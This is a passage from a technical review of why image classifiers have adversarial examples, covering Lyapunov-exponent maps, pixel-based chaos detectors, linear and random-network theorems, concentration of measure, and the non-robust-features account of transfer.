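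The maps also suggest a different reading of the results on the edge of chaos, because an average exponent near zero can hide large differences between inputs. After training, the exponents of narrow networks were centred on zero, and their distribution didn't depend on the initial weight variance unless the initial exponents were too large. Storm and colleagues attribute this to the ridges, because the network needs positive exponents on the boundary and negative ones elsewhere.

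### The path from a 9 to a 4

Storm and colleagues next trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons each on the MNIST digits, where it reached 98.88% accuracy. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so to draw the map in two dimensions, they inserted a layer of two neurons just before the output. They retrained only that layer and the output layer, and used the values entering the two neurons as coordinates.

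The digits formed ten clusters. Exponents were very small or negative at the centres of the clusters and clearly larger between them. Test images with larger exponents were misclassified more often, and their classifications were more uncertain. Storm and colleagues measured this uncertainty by training ten networks from different initial weights and combining their predictions. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

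They then followed one adversarial attack, which changed an image from the cluster of 9s in small steps towards a 4. The exponent was small at first, rose as the image approached the boundary, and fell again on the other side. The direction of greatest stretch was correlated with the direction of the attack.

The correlation is good evidence that the Jacobian contains information about attacks. But the path shows a problem with using the size of the exponent as a warning, because the attack began at an image with a small exponent and reached the largest exponents in the middle of the path. A small exponent at an image therefore doesn't rule out a nearby boundary. The two-dimensional map can't show reliably how close the boundary is, because a nonlinear projection distorts distances. Storm and colleagues traced only this one attack and didn't compare the networks' accuracy under attack.

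They do suggest that fading ridges may explain Mądry and colleagues' finding that wider networks resist attacks better. However, as they widened their own MNIST networks, the average exponent rose above zero and the exponents varied less between images. If large exponents meant vulnerability, these wide networks should have become vulnerable almost everywhere. The suggestion may still be right, but only if the contrast between exponents matters more than their size. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, have since applied the same measure to networks with continuous depth and tried to make them more robust by suppressing large exponents during training.

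### When the exponent misses the boundary

These studies found ridges by experiment but did not prove that a ridge must mark a boundary. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, show that whether a ridge marks a boundary depends on the classes, the loss used in training, and where in the network the exponent is measured. They compare measurements at the last hidden layer, the logit, and the probability. The logit is the raw score that the network converts to a probability. A classifier with two classes needs only one logit ℓ, and it chooses class 1 when ℓ is positive. The probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)).

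Their simplest case has two equally common classes. Each is a round cloud of points with a normal distribution, and both clouds have the same standard deviation σ. The best boundary is the line, or in higher dimensions the flat surface, halfway between the two centres. Let r be an input's distance from it, positive on the side of class 1, and let α be the distance between the centres divided by σ². Comparing the densities of the two clouds at an input gives

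ln(P(class 1)/P(class 0)) = αr.

Most classifiers train with a loss called cross-entropy, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities are correct. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the logit becomes exactly αr. Its slope, which Panahi and colleagues call the expansion, is α everywhere. The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−αr)), and its expansion is

(α/4) sech²(αr/2),

where sech u = 2/(e^u + e^(−u)). This function equals 1 at zero and falls off on both sides, so the expansion of the probability peaks at the boundary.

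If the network instead learns labels of −1 and +1 by minimising the squared error, its ideal output is tanh(αr/2). The expansion is then (α/2) sech²(αr/2), which also peaks at the boundary. Here are the values for α = 2:

| Distance r | Probability of class 1 | Expansion of the probability | Expansion of the cross-entropy logit | Expansion of the squared-error output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 |
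| 1 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.07 |

The two classifiers have the same boundary and make the same decisions, but only one has a ridge in its map of exponents at the logit. The cross-entropy classifier's map is uniform there and gains a ridge only in the last step, because the conversion to probabilities flattens out near 0 and 1.

The theory assumes ideal training, but its prediction nearly held for a network with four hidden neurons, which Panahi and colleagues trained on 20,000 points using cross-entropy. The expansion of the network's probability peaked at 0.507 rather than the predicted 0.5.

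The ridges that Storm and colleagues measured are still valid. Their toy classes meet at a sharp circle, whereas the Gaussian clouds overlap and the correct probability changes gradually. But the Gaussian result shows that exponents are not always highest at a boundary.

With three classes, even the probability can lack a ridge. Panahi and colleagues place three Gaussian clouds at the corners of an equilateral triangle. On the boundary between two of the classes, each has probability a and the third has 1 − 2a. At the centre of the triangle, all three tie and a is 1/3. Far out along the boundary, the third class becomes negligible and a approaches 1/2. The most sensitive direction crosses the boundary at right angles all the way along, but the size of the expansion changes character at

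a = (√57 − 3)/12 ≈ 0.379.

Above this value, the expansion peaks at the boundary. Below it, the expansion has a local minimum there and rises on either side. This happens because the expansion is largest when two classes share nearly all the probability. Near the centre, all three classes have substantial probability, and a step off the boundary lowers the probability of one, which leaves more for the other two to share. For an input with probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, the expansion is 0.35, up to a constant that depends on the clouds. A step towards the first class that changes the probabilities to about 0.46, 0.25 and 0.29 raises it to about 0.375. Panahi and colleagues trained another small network on such data and found the predicted minimum at a = 0.35 and the predicted maximum at a = 0.40.

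### Sensitivity that the output ignores

The last hidden layer, where Storm and colleagues measured their exponents, has a further complication. It may respond strongly to changes that the output layer then discards. Panahi and colleagues construct a network whose hidden layer computes two numbers from an input x:

h₁ = tanh(x), h₂ = tanh(2(x − 1)).

The logit is h₁, so the boundary lies at x = 0 and h₂ doesn't affect the answer. The expansion of the hidden layer is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes of h₁ and h₂. The part that the output uses, which they call task-visible expansion, is the slope of h₁ alone.

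| Input | Task-visible expansion | Hidden expansion |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0, on the boundary | 1 | 1.01 |
| x = 1, away from it | 0.42 | 2.04 |

A map of hidden exponents would have its ridge near x = 1, where the classifier's answer doesn't change, so someone using it to find attacks would look in the wrong place. However, Panahi and colleagues point out that a small change to the output layer's weights could make the hidden sensitivity affect the answer. This might matter if someone retrains that layer for a new task.

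### Distance needs the margin as well

An attacker wants to know how far an input is from the boundary. Panahi and colleagues estimate this distance with the linear robustness radius,

ρ = |ℓ| / ‖∇ℓ‖,

the size of the logit divided by the length of its gradient with respect to the input. To derive it, replace the logit near the input by a straight slope and find the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that brings it to zero. The best change points straight down the slope. For two classes, |ℓ| is the margin, so the formula makes precise the rule of thumb that distance is roughly the margin divided by the slope.

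The exponent at the logit gives only the denominator of the radius. If the network has n layers up to the logit, then ‖∇ℓ‖ = e^(λn), and the radius is |ℓ|·e^(−λn). Two inputs with the same gradient length of 2, and therefore the same exponent, have radii of 0.1 and 2 if their logits are 0.2 and 4. In the cross-entropy classifier for two Gaussian clouds, the exponent is the same at every input, but the distance to the boundary ranges from zero upward with no limit, so only the margin shows which inputs are easy to attack. An exponent alone therefore can't measure vulnerability, and an exponent from a hidden layer is even less useful because it may include expansion that doesn't affect the output.

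The linear radius also has a weakness, because it relies on the slope at the starting point. For the cross-entropy classifier, it equals αr/α = r, which is the true distance. For the squared-error classifier, it equals sinh(αr)/α. With α = 2, an input at a true distance of 1 gets a radius of 1.8, and an input at a distance of 2 gets 13.6. The squared-error output is nearly flat far from the boundary, so a straight line drawn from there doesn't account for how steep the output becomes closer to the boundary. The attack from a 9 to a 4 similarly had small exponents at the start and larger ones later. On such a path, a calculation from the first image alone is likely to overstate how safe that image is.

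This matters for Panahi and colleagues' evidence on robustness. They trained a small network to separate two interleaved crescents of points, a standard test problem called two moons. They then continued training two copies, one with the ordinary loss and the other with extra penalties that discouraged sensitivity away from the boundary and any change in the original logits. The penalties worked as intended on the hidden layer. In the ordinary copy, 924 of 4,813 test points had a larger hidden expansion than the nearest boundary point, compared with 6 in the other copy. Accuracy was almost identical, at 96.94% and 96.96%.

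The median linear radius rose from 0.95 to 2.18, which Panahi and colleagues count as improved robustness. But they designed the training to keep the boundary in place, so the true distances to it probably changed much less than the radius did. The penalties favour a logit that is flatter away from the boundary, and as the squared-error classifier shows, flattening alone can inflate the radius. An attack on both copies would have shown how much of the gain was real, but Panahi and colleagues don't report one.

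### Detectors that treat pixels as a time series

Two groups have used Lyapunov exponents to detect adversarial images before they reach a classifier. Both compute the exponents of the image, not the network.

Prabhu, Desai and Whaley (2018), in *On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbations*, laid the rows of 28 × 28 pixel MNIST images end to end, turning each image into a list of 784 numbers. They treated the list as a time series, with position as time, and estimated four Lyapunov exponents using a standard method for measurements of an unknown system. The method compares similar stretches of the series and estimates how the differences between them grow. Adversarial images tended to have more positive exponents.

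They trained their detector on the exponents of 200 unaltered images, and it flagged any image whose exponents were unusual. They tested it on 200 other unaltered images and 100 adversarial ones, made with an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for a change to the image that is small in the L2 norm. The detector caught all 100 adversarial images but also rejected 16.5% of the unaltered ones. When they added noisy images to the training set, false alarms fell to 15%, but the detector missed one adversarial image.

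Results on other attacks varied widely. With all four exponents, the detector caught every image made by the PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues and 62% to 80% of those made by the fast gradient sign method. It caught only 4% of the images from the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), which alters a few influential pixels. Prabhu and colleagues also trained a second detector on all but one of the attacks and tested it on the one left out. It did very well on four of the five attacks but only slightly better than chance on JSMA.

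Pedraza and colleagues (2020), in *Approaching Adversarial Example Classification with Chaos Theory*, extended the tests to twelve attacks and three collections of images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10. They calculated the same four exponents and trained a standard classifier to separate adversarial from unaltered images. On MNIST, its accuracy closely followed the number of pixels that an attack had changed:

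| Attack | Average pixels changed, out of 784 | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 18 | 62% |
| Sparse L1 descent | 20 | 63% |
| Elastic-net attack | 110 | 74% |
| Small rotations and shifts | 334 | 80% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 658 | 100% |
| PGD | 784 | 100% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The pattern suggests a simpler explanation than chaos. An MNIST digit sits on a plain background, and an attack that changes nearly every pixel covers that background with faint noise. A measure of irregularity in the list of pixels will detect this noise whether or not the classifier is sensitive.

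Two other results support the same conclusion. Pedraza and colleagues replaced the exponents with the Shannon entropy of the image, which measures how evenly its pixels are spread over the possible brightness levels. Entropy ignores the order of the pixels, so it measures no dynamics, yet it averaged 88% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 91% for the exponents. Histogram equalisation, a routine contrast adjustment, cut the detection of Carlini and Wagner's attack from 100% to below 58%. On CIFAR-10, where backgrounds are less plain, the exponents averaged only 69% and entropy 62%. Combining entropy with the exponents raised the averages to 93% on MNIST, 86% on Fashion-MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10.

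Adding a certain kind of Gaussian noise raised the detection of JSMA attacks on MNIST from 62% to 100%. This result is hard to interpret because the paper describes adding the noise to both clean and adversarial images in one place, but mentions only the adversarial ones in another. If only the adversarial images received the noise, the detector was recognising the noise itself.

Kent objects that both detectors rest on "loose theoretical ground". An exponent describes how an input's path compares with those of its neighbours, so its value for a single input is meaningful only relative to similar inputs. An adversarial image also isn't necessarily a better starting point for further attacks. The path from a 9 to a 4 supports his objection, because the network's exponent can be small again once an attack has moved an image well past the boundary. A detector based on the network's own exponents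 could miss such images and flag ambiguous but genuine digits instead.

An even more basic problem with using pixels is that a Lyapunov exponent describes a rule that turns one state into the next, and no such rule generates a photograph's pixels from left to right. The calculation also doesn't involve the classifier, so an image has the same exponents whether or not it fools a given network. Pedraza and colleagues assume that deep networks are chaotic, but their results can't test that assumption. They recommend that future work examine the network's internal values.

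Neither group tested its detector against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed by an opponent who knows about the detector. Every attack in both papers aimed to fool only the classifier, even in the tests on an unfamiliar attack or with added noise. Vulnerability to adaptive attacks was already a recognised weakness of such methods. Gebhart (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, cites a review which found that earlier detectors performed poorly against attacks, especially when the attacker knew how they worked. An attacker wouldn't need a new method to get past Prabhu and colleagues' detector, since JSMA already does so 96% of the time.

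## Do models without depth or chaotic dynamics have adversarial examples too?

A classifier with no hidden layers can be just as easy to fool as a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this in 2014 with a shallow softmax classifier, which computes one linear score per class. They attacked it on the MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its error rate rose to 99.9%. Under the same attack, a maxout network, a deeper model whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4% wrong. A change of 0.25 is large, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and people can still read the altered digits.

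The shallow model, a logistic regression with a single linear score, was good at telling 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. The attack raised that rate to 99%.

### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and chooses a class by the score's sign. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε (an L-infinity limit) can raise every input with a positive weight by ε and lower every input with a negative weight by ε. This raises the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of inputs. If ε and m stay the same, the change in the score grows in proportion to n.

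Suppose a linear model has 10,000 inputs and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The weight vector has an L2 norm of √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1. Changing each input by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the attacker picks the sign of each change at random, the 10,000 contributions of ±0.0001 mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.01.

The worst change has an L2 length of √10,000 × 0.01, which is also 1. The classifier therefore turns an input change of length 1 into a score change of 1, and it amplifies no other change by more. Since the maximum amplification is 1, its logarithm, the exponent, is zero. Yet the attacker can flip the answer for any input whose score lies between −1 and 1. In Kent's root-mean-square units, the same classifier would have a susceptibility ratio of 100, only because it has 10,000 inputs and one output.

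High dimension alone doesn't make a linear model easy to attack, though. Suppose the average members of two classes differ by 0.1 in each of those inputs, always in the direction that the weights favour. Their scores then differ by 10. If the boundary is halfway between them, each is 5 away from it, and the attacker has to change every input by 0.05 instead of 0.01. Adding more inputs of the same kind doesn't help the attacker, because the gap between the classes' scores grows as fast as the change in score that the attacker can cause. The linear explanation therefore works only if the classes differ weakly, on average, in the many inputs that the model uses.

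Goodfellow and colleagues extended the explanation to deep networks by arguing that designers deliberately make them nearly linear because such networks are easier to train. ReLU, for example, is linear on either side of zero. As evidence, they showed that a one-step attack, which treats the loss as linear, also fooled deep networks. But near-linearity can't fully explain adversarial examples in every network. Mądry and colleagues found that many-step attacks could still fool networks trained against one-step attacks, so the slope of the loss in those networks must change within the perturbation size the attack allows.

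### Networks with random weights

Mathematicians have since proved a version of the linear explanation for networks with random weights. In most of these theorems, the network outputs a single number, and the sign of that number is the predicted class. There are no correct labels, so an adversarial example is a nearby input whose output has the opposite sign.

A random linear classifier is the simplest case. In d dimensions, a random weight vector w is almost perpendicular to any given input x, so the score is only about ‖w‖·‖x‖/√d. Dividing by the slope, ‖w‖, gives a distance to the boundary of about ‖x‖/√d, which is 1% of the length of x when d = 10,000. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* points out that an attacker can't do much better than this against such a classifier, which makes ‖x‖/√d a natural benchmark.

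Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* that many random ReLU networks are about as vulnerable, using an attacker that follows the gradient in very small steps. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step is enough for two-layer networks. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to more layers in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers a broader range of activation functions, and *Most Convolutional Networks* covers convolutional networks.

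| Source | Random networks covered | Condition on width | Size of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer is a vanishing fraction of the one before | ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, smooth activation or ReLU | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also somewhat more than d | Order of ‖x‖/√d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | The narrowest layer exceeds a power of the logarithm of the widest | Order of ‖x‖/√d, with a factor that grows exponentially with depth |
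| *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* | Two layers, general activations | Width grows along with d | A share of ‖x‖ that tends to zero |
| *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* | Convolutional, fixed depth, smooth activations | Width doesn't increase too much between layers | Order of ‖x‖/√d for typical inputs |

Bubeck and colleagues explain why the attack works. They scale the input so that its length is √d, where d is the input dimension. The score and the length of the gradient are then both about 1, so the attacker has to move a distance of about 1. The gradient changes noticeably only over distances comparable to √d, which is 100 when d is 10,000. The network is therefore nearly linear over the distance the attacker has to move, and one step along the gradient changes the sign of the score. For ReLU networks,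 they could even use the same direction for every input. The function may be very complicated over longer distances, like the tangled curves that Poole and colleagues found in random networks, but the attacker doesn't have to move that far.

None of these theorems requires the network to be in the chaotic phase. Bartlett and colleagues use a weight variance that corresponds to χ = 1/2, so each layer shrinks both the signal and any small difference by a factor of about √2, and the distance to the boundary stays the same. More generally, multiplying the weights of a ReLU network without biases by a positive constant changes the size of its score but not its sign. The theorem therefore holds for any weight variance, on either side of the edge of chaos.

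Great depth can even remove adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues prove that when the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network may give almost the same output for every input, so an attacker can't change the classification. They don't know how sensitivity changes between fixed depth and depths this large.

It is less clear how well these results apply to trained networks. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin call the random setting "somewhat artificial" in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. In a small test, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, after rescaling the images to length 28 so that ‖x‖/√d equalled 1. For most of 1,000 images, they found an adversarial example within a few units of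 the original. That distance is roughly what the theorems predict, but this is one experiment on an easy task.

### How slowly the worst case grows with depth

The quantity χ describes random changes, which leaves room for exponential growth in the direction that an attacker would choose. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, largely rule this out for very wide random ReLU networks. They set the weight variance at the edge of chaos, χ = 1, and study the Lipschitz constant. With L hidden layers, d inputs and no biases, its size in the L2 norm is

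√(d · ln(eL)),

up to a constant factor. The factor √ln(eL) is 1 for one hidden layer, 1.8 for ten and 2.4 for a hundred. If the slope grew by 10% per layer instead, going from one layer to a hundred would multiply it by more than 12,000.

The other factor, √d, does not depend on depth. In these networks, a small random change to the input typically moves the score by about the length of the change, while the worst change of the same length moves it about √d times as far. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of 100, as in the linear example. So almost all of the attacker's advantage is already present with a single hidden layer.

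The answer is less exact when biases are random. For common bias distributions, Dirksen and colleagues prove an upper bound that grows no faster than √L, where L is the depth. An earlier bound grew exponentially with L, but only because of the method of proof.

Dirksen and colleagues' result for networks without biases requires a width of at least about d·L⁶·ln(eL). For MNIST images and ten hidden layers, that is more than two billion neurons per layer, before multiplying by an unspecified constant, and no one builds networks that wide. For smooth activation functions, the upper bound they cite still grows exponentially with depth, so their slow growth applies only to ReLU. Even so, the result fits Kent's trained networks, where adding layers also increased sensitivity far more slowly than exponentially.

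### When almost every point lies near a boundary

Other theorems assume nothing about the classifier. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that a quantity that depends only slightly on each of many coordinates tends to have almost the same value at nearly every point. If that quantity decides the class, nearly every point is close to the boundary.

Bastounis and colleagues work through an example on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Points are spread evenly over the sphere, and the class depends on whether a point lies in the northern or southern hemisphere, that is, on the sign of its first coordinate x₁. The bound takes three steps:

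1. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, and all coordinates have the same distribution, so the average of x₁² is 1/n.
2. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can exceed its average by a lot. Here it gives P(x₁² ≥ a) ≤ 1/(na) for any positive a.
3. Setting a = 1/√n gives P(|x₁| ≥ n^(−1/4)) ≤ 1/√n.

With n = 10,000, at most 1% of points lie 0.1 or more from the plane of the equator. For the rest, a change barely longer than 0.1 is enough to cross it. The actual share is far below 1%, since x₁ has a standard deviation of 0.01.

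In this example, a point that crosses the equator changes class, so a perfect classifier makes no mistake by changing its answer there. The example would describe adversarial examples only if a person saw no difference between the points on either side and judged that the same label applies to both.

Gilmer and co-authors (2018) avoided this problem by using two separate spheres, one inside the other, with one class on each. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Gilmer's team proved that if a classifier misclassifies any small constant share of a sphere in n dimensions, perturbations of order 1/√n fool it on average. Of all regions that cover a given share of a sphere, a cap (the part cut off by a flat plane) is on average farthest from the remaining points. Even if the errors fill a cap that covers 1% of a sphere in 10,000 dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest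 error is only about 0.023 of the radius. A classifier on these spheres has to be almost perfect to be robust, because reducing the errors to one in a million points only doubles this distance, to about 0.048.

Shafahi and co-authors (2019) generalised the argument to other shapes and norms. They showed that if the data aren't too concentrated in a small region, most points have a small adversarial perturbation whatever the classifier. Fawzi and co-authors (2018) assumed instead that a smooth function generates the data from normally distributed random numbers. They found that sensitivity grows with dimension and that a perturbation that fools one accurate classifier can fool another, which is one possible explanation of transfer.

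The theorems do not depend on layers, so they apply equally to a deep network, a decision tree or a method that copies the label of the nearest training example, provided the data meet the conditions.

### Why random noise rarely finds the weak direction

A classifier can withstand heavy random noise and still fail under a tiny change chosen to fool it. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, 2024) compared the two. They split three image collections into two-class tasks and trained a convolutional network on each. For each image they attacked successfully, they recorded the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation they had found. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long and checked whether any caused an error. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used an existing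 ResNet50 and tested only random perturbations up to 10 times as long.

| Test images | Clean accuracy | Images open to attack | Of these, fooled by noise up to 2× as long | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |

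Geometry explains most of this gap. In n dimensions, a random change has a component of only about 1/√n of its length in any particular direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise has to be about 55 times as long as the worst-case change before it typically moves just as far towards a flat boundary. For a flat boundary at distance ε and noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ, Sutton and colleagues prove that a single draw crosses the boundary with probability at most

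½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For CIFAR-10 and noise up to ten times as long, this chance is about one in ten million. Together, 2,000 draws should then fool at most 0.02% of images, compared with the 40.6% that Sutton and colleagues measured. So the real boundaries can't all be flat planes at the distances they recorded. One likely reason is that their attack searched along a single gradient direction and may have missed a nearer crossing. If the true boundary were half as far away, at least one of the 2,000 draws would almost certainly cross it. The boundaries may also curve towards the image.

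Sutton and colleagues also construct a model in which the same contrast appears without any steep slopes. Two classes fill two balls of radius 1 whose centres are 0.1 apart, so the balls overlap almost entirely, and a flat boundary runs halfway between the centres. In 10,000 dimensions, with points spread evenly through each ball, their bounds give:

- an error rate below 2 in a million on unaltered points;
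- a successful attack of length 0.1 on all but 2 in a million points;
- an error rate below 0.4% under random changes of up to 0.5, five times as long.

They conclude that adversarial examples can arise without a large Jacobian, whereas Szegedy and his co-authors had suggested that instability in the network caused them.

The contrast between random noise and an attack depends on a gap between typical points and the boundary. In high dimensions, even a small gap protects against random noise, but not against an attacker. Sutton and colleagues also study a variant without this gap, in which the two classes fill half-balls that meet along their flat faces. Points then lie right up to the boundary, and random noise of a fixed size flips a noticeable share of them, however high the dimension.

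In a chaotic system, by contrast, almost any small difference eventually becomes large. Suppose a system with 10,000 dimensions doubles differences along one direction at every step. A random change starts with a component in that direction about 100 times smaller than that of a worst-case change of the same length. Seven doublings multiply that component by 128, so the random change is then at least as disruptive as the worst-case change was seven steps earlier. A linear classifier has no later steps, so random noise stays about 100 times weaker than a worst-case change. The resistance to noise that Sutton and colleagues measured therefore counts against the idea that trained classifiers are chaotic in the way the doubling map is. It doesn't exclude some amplification, since a network might produce its answer before the noise has grown enough to change it.

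Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial examples when training or testing a classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network with random changes to every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples lowered this to 17.9%. Sutton and colleagues found that training with heavy noise on CIFAR-10 barely reduced vulnerability and lowered accuracy a lot.

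### Are photographs spread out enough?

The main reply to the concentration theorems is that real images may not meet their conditions, which require data that fill a large part of a high-dimensional space. Photographs probably don't, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours and nearly every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. If photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, the smaller number may be the relevant dimension for changes that keep an image looking like a photograph. A typical point on a unit sphere is about 0.14 from the plane of the equator in 50 dimensions, and about 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions.

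The classes could also be far apart. If two classes lie in balls of radius 0.1 whose centres are 1 apart, a flat boundary halfway between them is at least 0.4 from every point in either ball, in any number of dimensions. Researchers can measure whether the classes in real image collections have gaps like this.

Daniely and Schacham also object, arguing that adversarial examples are interesting because people solve the same tasks without being fooled, which means that a robust classifier exists. A theorem showing that every classifier is vulnerable can't apply to such a task. This seems right for perturbations that people can't see, and it makes the sphere a poor model of photographs, even if the proof is sound. Bastounis and colleagues, by contrast, consider the theorems a plausible high-level explanation of classifiers' vulnerability, but they acknowledge a gap between the proofs and practice.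 They expect future theorems to use assumptions that are easier to check, for example about the effective dimension of the data.

The reply doesn't affect the linear example or the theorems on random networks, which hold for any distribution of inputs. Well-separated classes don't guarantee robustness to adversarial examples either. Bastounis and colleagues describe a proof by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić that, for a given network size, there are well-separated datasets on which every accurate network of that size is vulnerable. A larger network can be accurate and stable on the same data, and the extra size can come from adding layers.

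## Is the sensitivity arbitrary, or does it follow patterns in the data?

A perturbation made for one network often fools another that started from different random weights. Random weights are enough to make a network vulnerable, so the directions in which a trained network is vulnerable might be accidents of its own weights. If they were, perturbations should rarely transfer between networks. Transfer should be rarer still if the cause were chaos, because a small change to a chaotic system's rule ruins a forecast just as a small change to its starting point does, and two separately trained networks have quite different weights.

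### How often perturbations carry over

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and used PGD to alter images so that the network would assign each one to a particular wrong class. He then tested the altered images on a newly trained ResNet18, counting an attack as successful only if this network chose the same wrong class. The attacks succeeded 52.1% of the time with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and 82.5% of the time with an L2 budget of 2.5, which is five times the usual one. For comparison, a network that misclassifies 5% of unaltered images, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, picks any given wrong class about 0.6% of the time.

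Those two networks had the same architecture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues made adversarial examples for a ResNet-50 and tested them on classifiers with five architectures. The transfer rate depended on the architecture, and they found a way to predict it, described below.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-authors built universal perturbations, each of which can cause errors when added to many different images. This shows that the weak directions don't change erratically from one image to the next, but not that they come from the data, since Bubeck and colleagues found a direction that works for every input even in random, untrained ReLU networks. Transfer between separately trained models is a better test of whether the directions come from the data.

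### Patterns that predict the label but that people don't see

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to the patterns that networks learn. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. An attacker can reverse a faint pattern with a small change. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns, so the same change fools many of them.

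Their definitions are for two classes, with labels y = −1 and y = +1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is ρ-useful, for some positive ρ, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over images. It is γ-robustly useful, for some positive γ, if the average stays at or above γ when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every image:

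E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature f predicts the label y on unaltered images, but an attacker can push the average of y·f below zero. Suppose y is 1 or −1, and f equals y for 90% of images and −y for the rest, so the average is 0.8. If the attacker can shift f by at most 0.5, the average can fall only to 0.3, and the feature is robust. If the attacker can shift f by 2, the average can fall to −1.2, and the feature predicts the wrong class.

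Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two classes with normal distributions, where the best classifier is linear. If the measurements are independent, this classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. For example, if one measurement averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and a second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, their weights are 1 and 40. The classifier is 98.7% accurate, but an attacker who can move each input by an L2 distance of 0.2 reduces that to about 9%. The classifier's score changes steeply along the second measurement because a small difference there is so informative about the class. Dropping that measurement would make the classifier less vulnerable to this attack but also less accurate.

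### Making a network robust by changing its data

To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they started from another image chosen at random and changed its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network produced nearly the same values as it did for the training image. They then gave the new image the training image's label. The features that network uses still predicted the label, but anything left over from the random starting image should not have.

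They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks. As a control, they made a second set of images using an ordinary network instead of a robust one.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
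| Ordinary, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The networks in the first three rows were all trained in the ordinary way, so the robustness in the third must come from the images. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture, which makes it unlikely that the images just encoded the old network's weights. But the effect is partial, since the new network still fails on 78% of test images at a budget of 0.5. Ilyas and colleagues checked their figures with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a second loss, but both checks use gradients, so a different kind of attack might lower the measured robustness further.

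### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Their better-known experiment used perturbations to teach a classifier. They altered each training image, by an L2 distance of at most 0.5, so that an ordinary network would put it in a chosen class, then labelled it with that class. For example, an image of a dog perturbed slightly towards "cat" was labelled "cat". To a person, the images looked almost unchanged and the labels looked wrong.

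In one version the researchers chose the new class at random, and in the other they always took the next class in the list. They then trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. They repeated this on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine groups of animals.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
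|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

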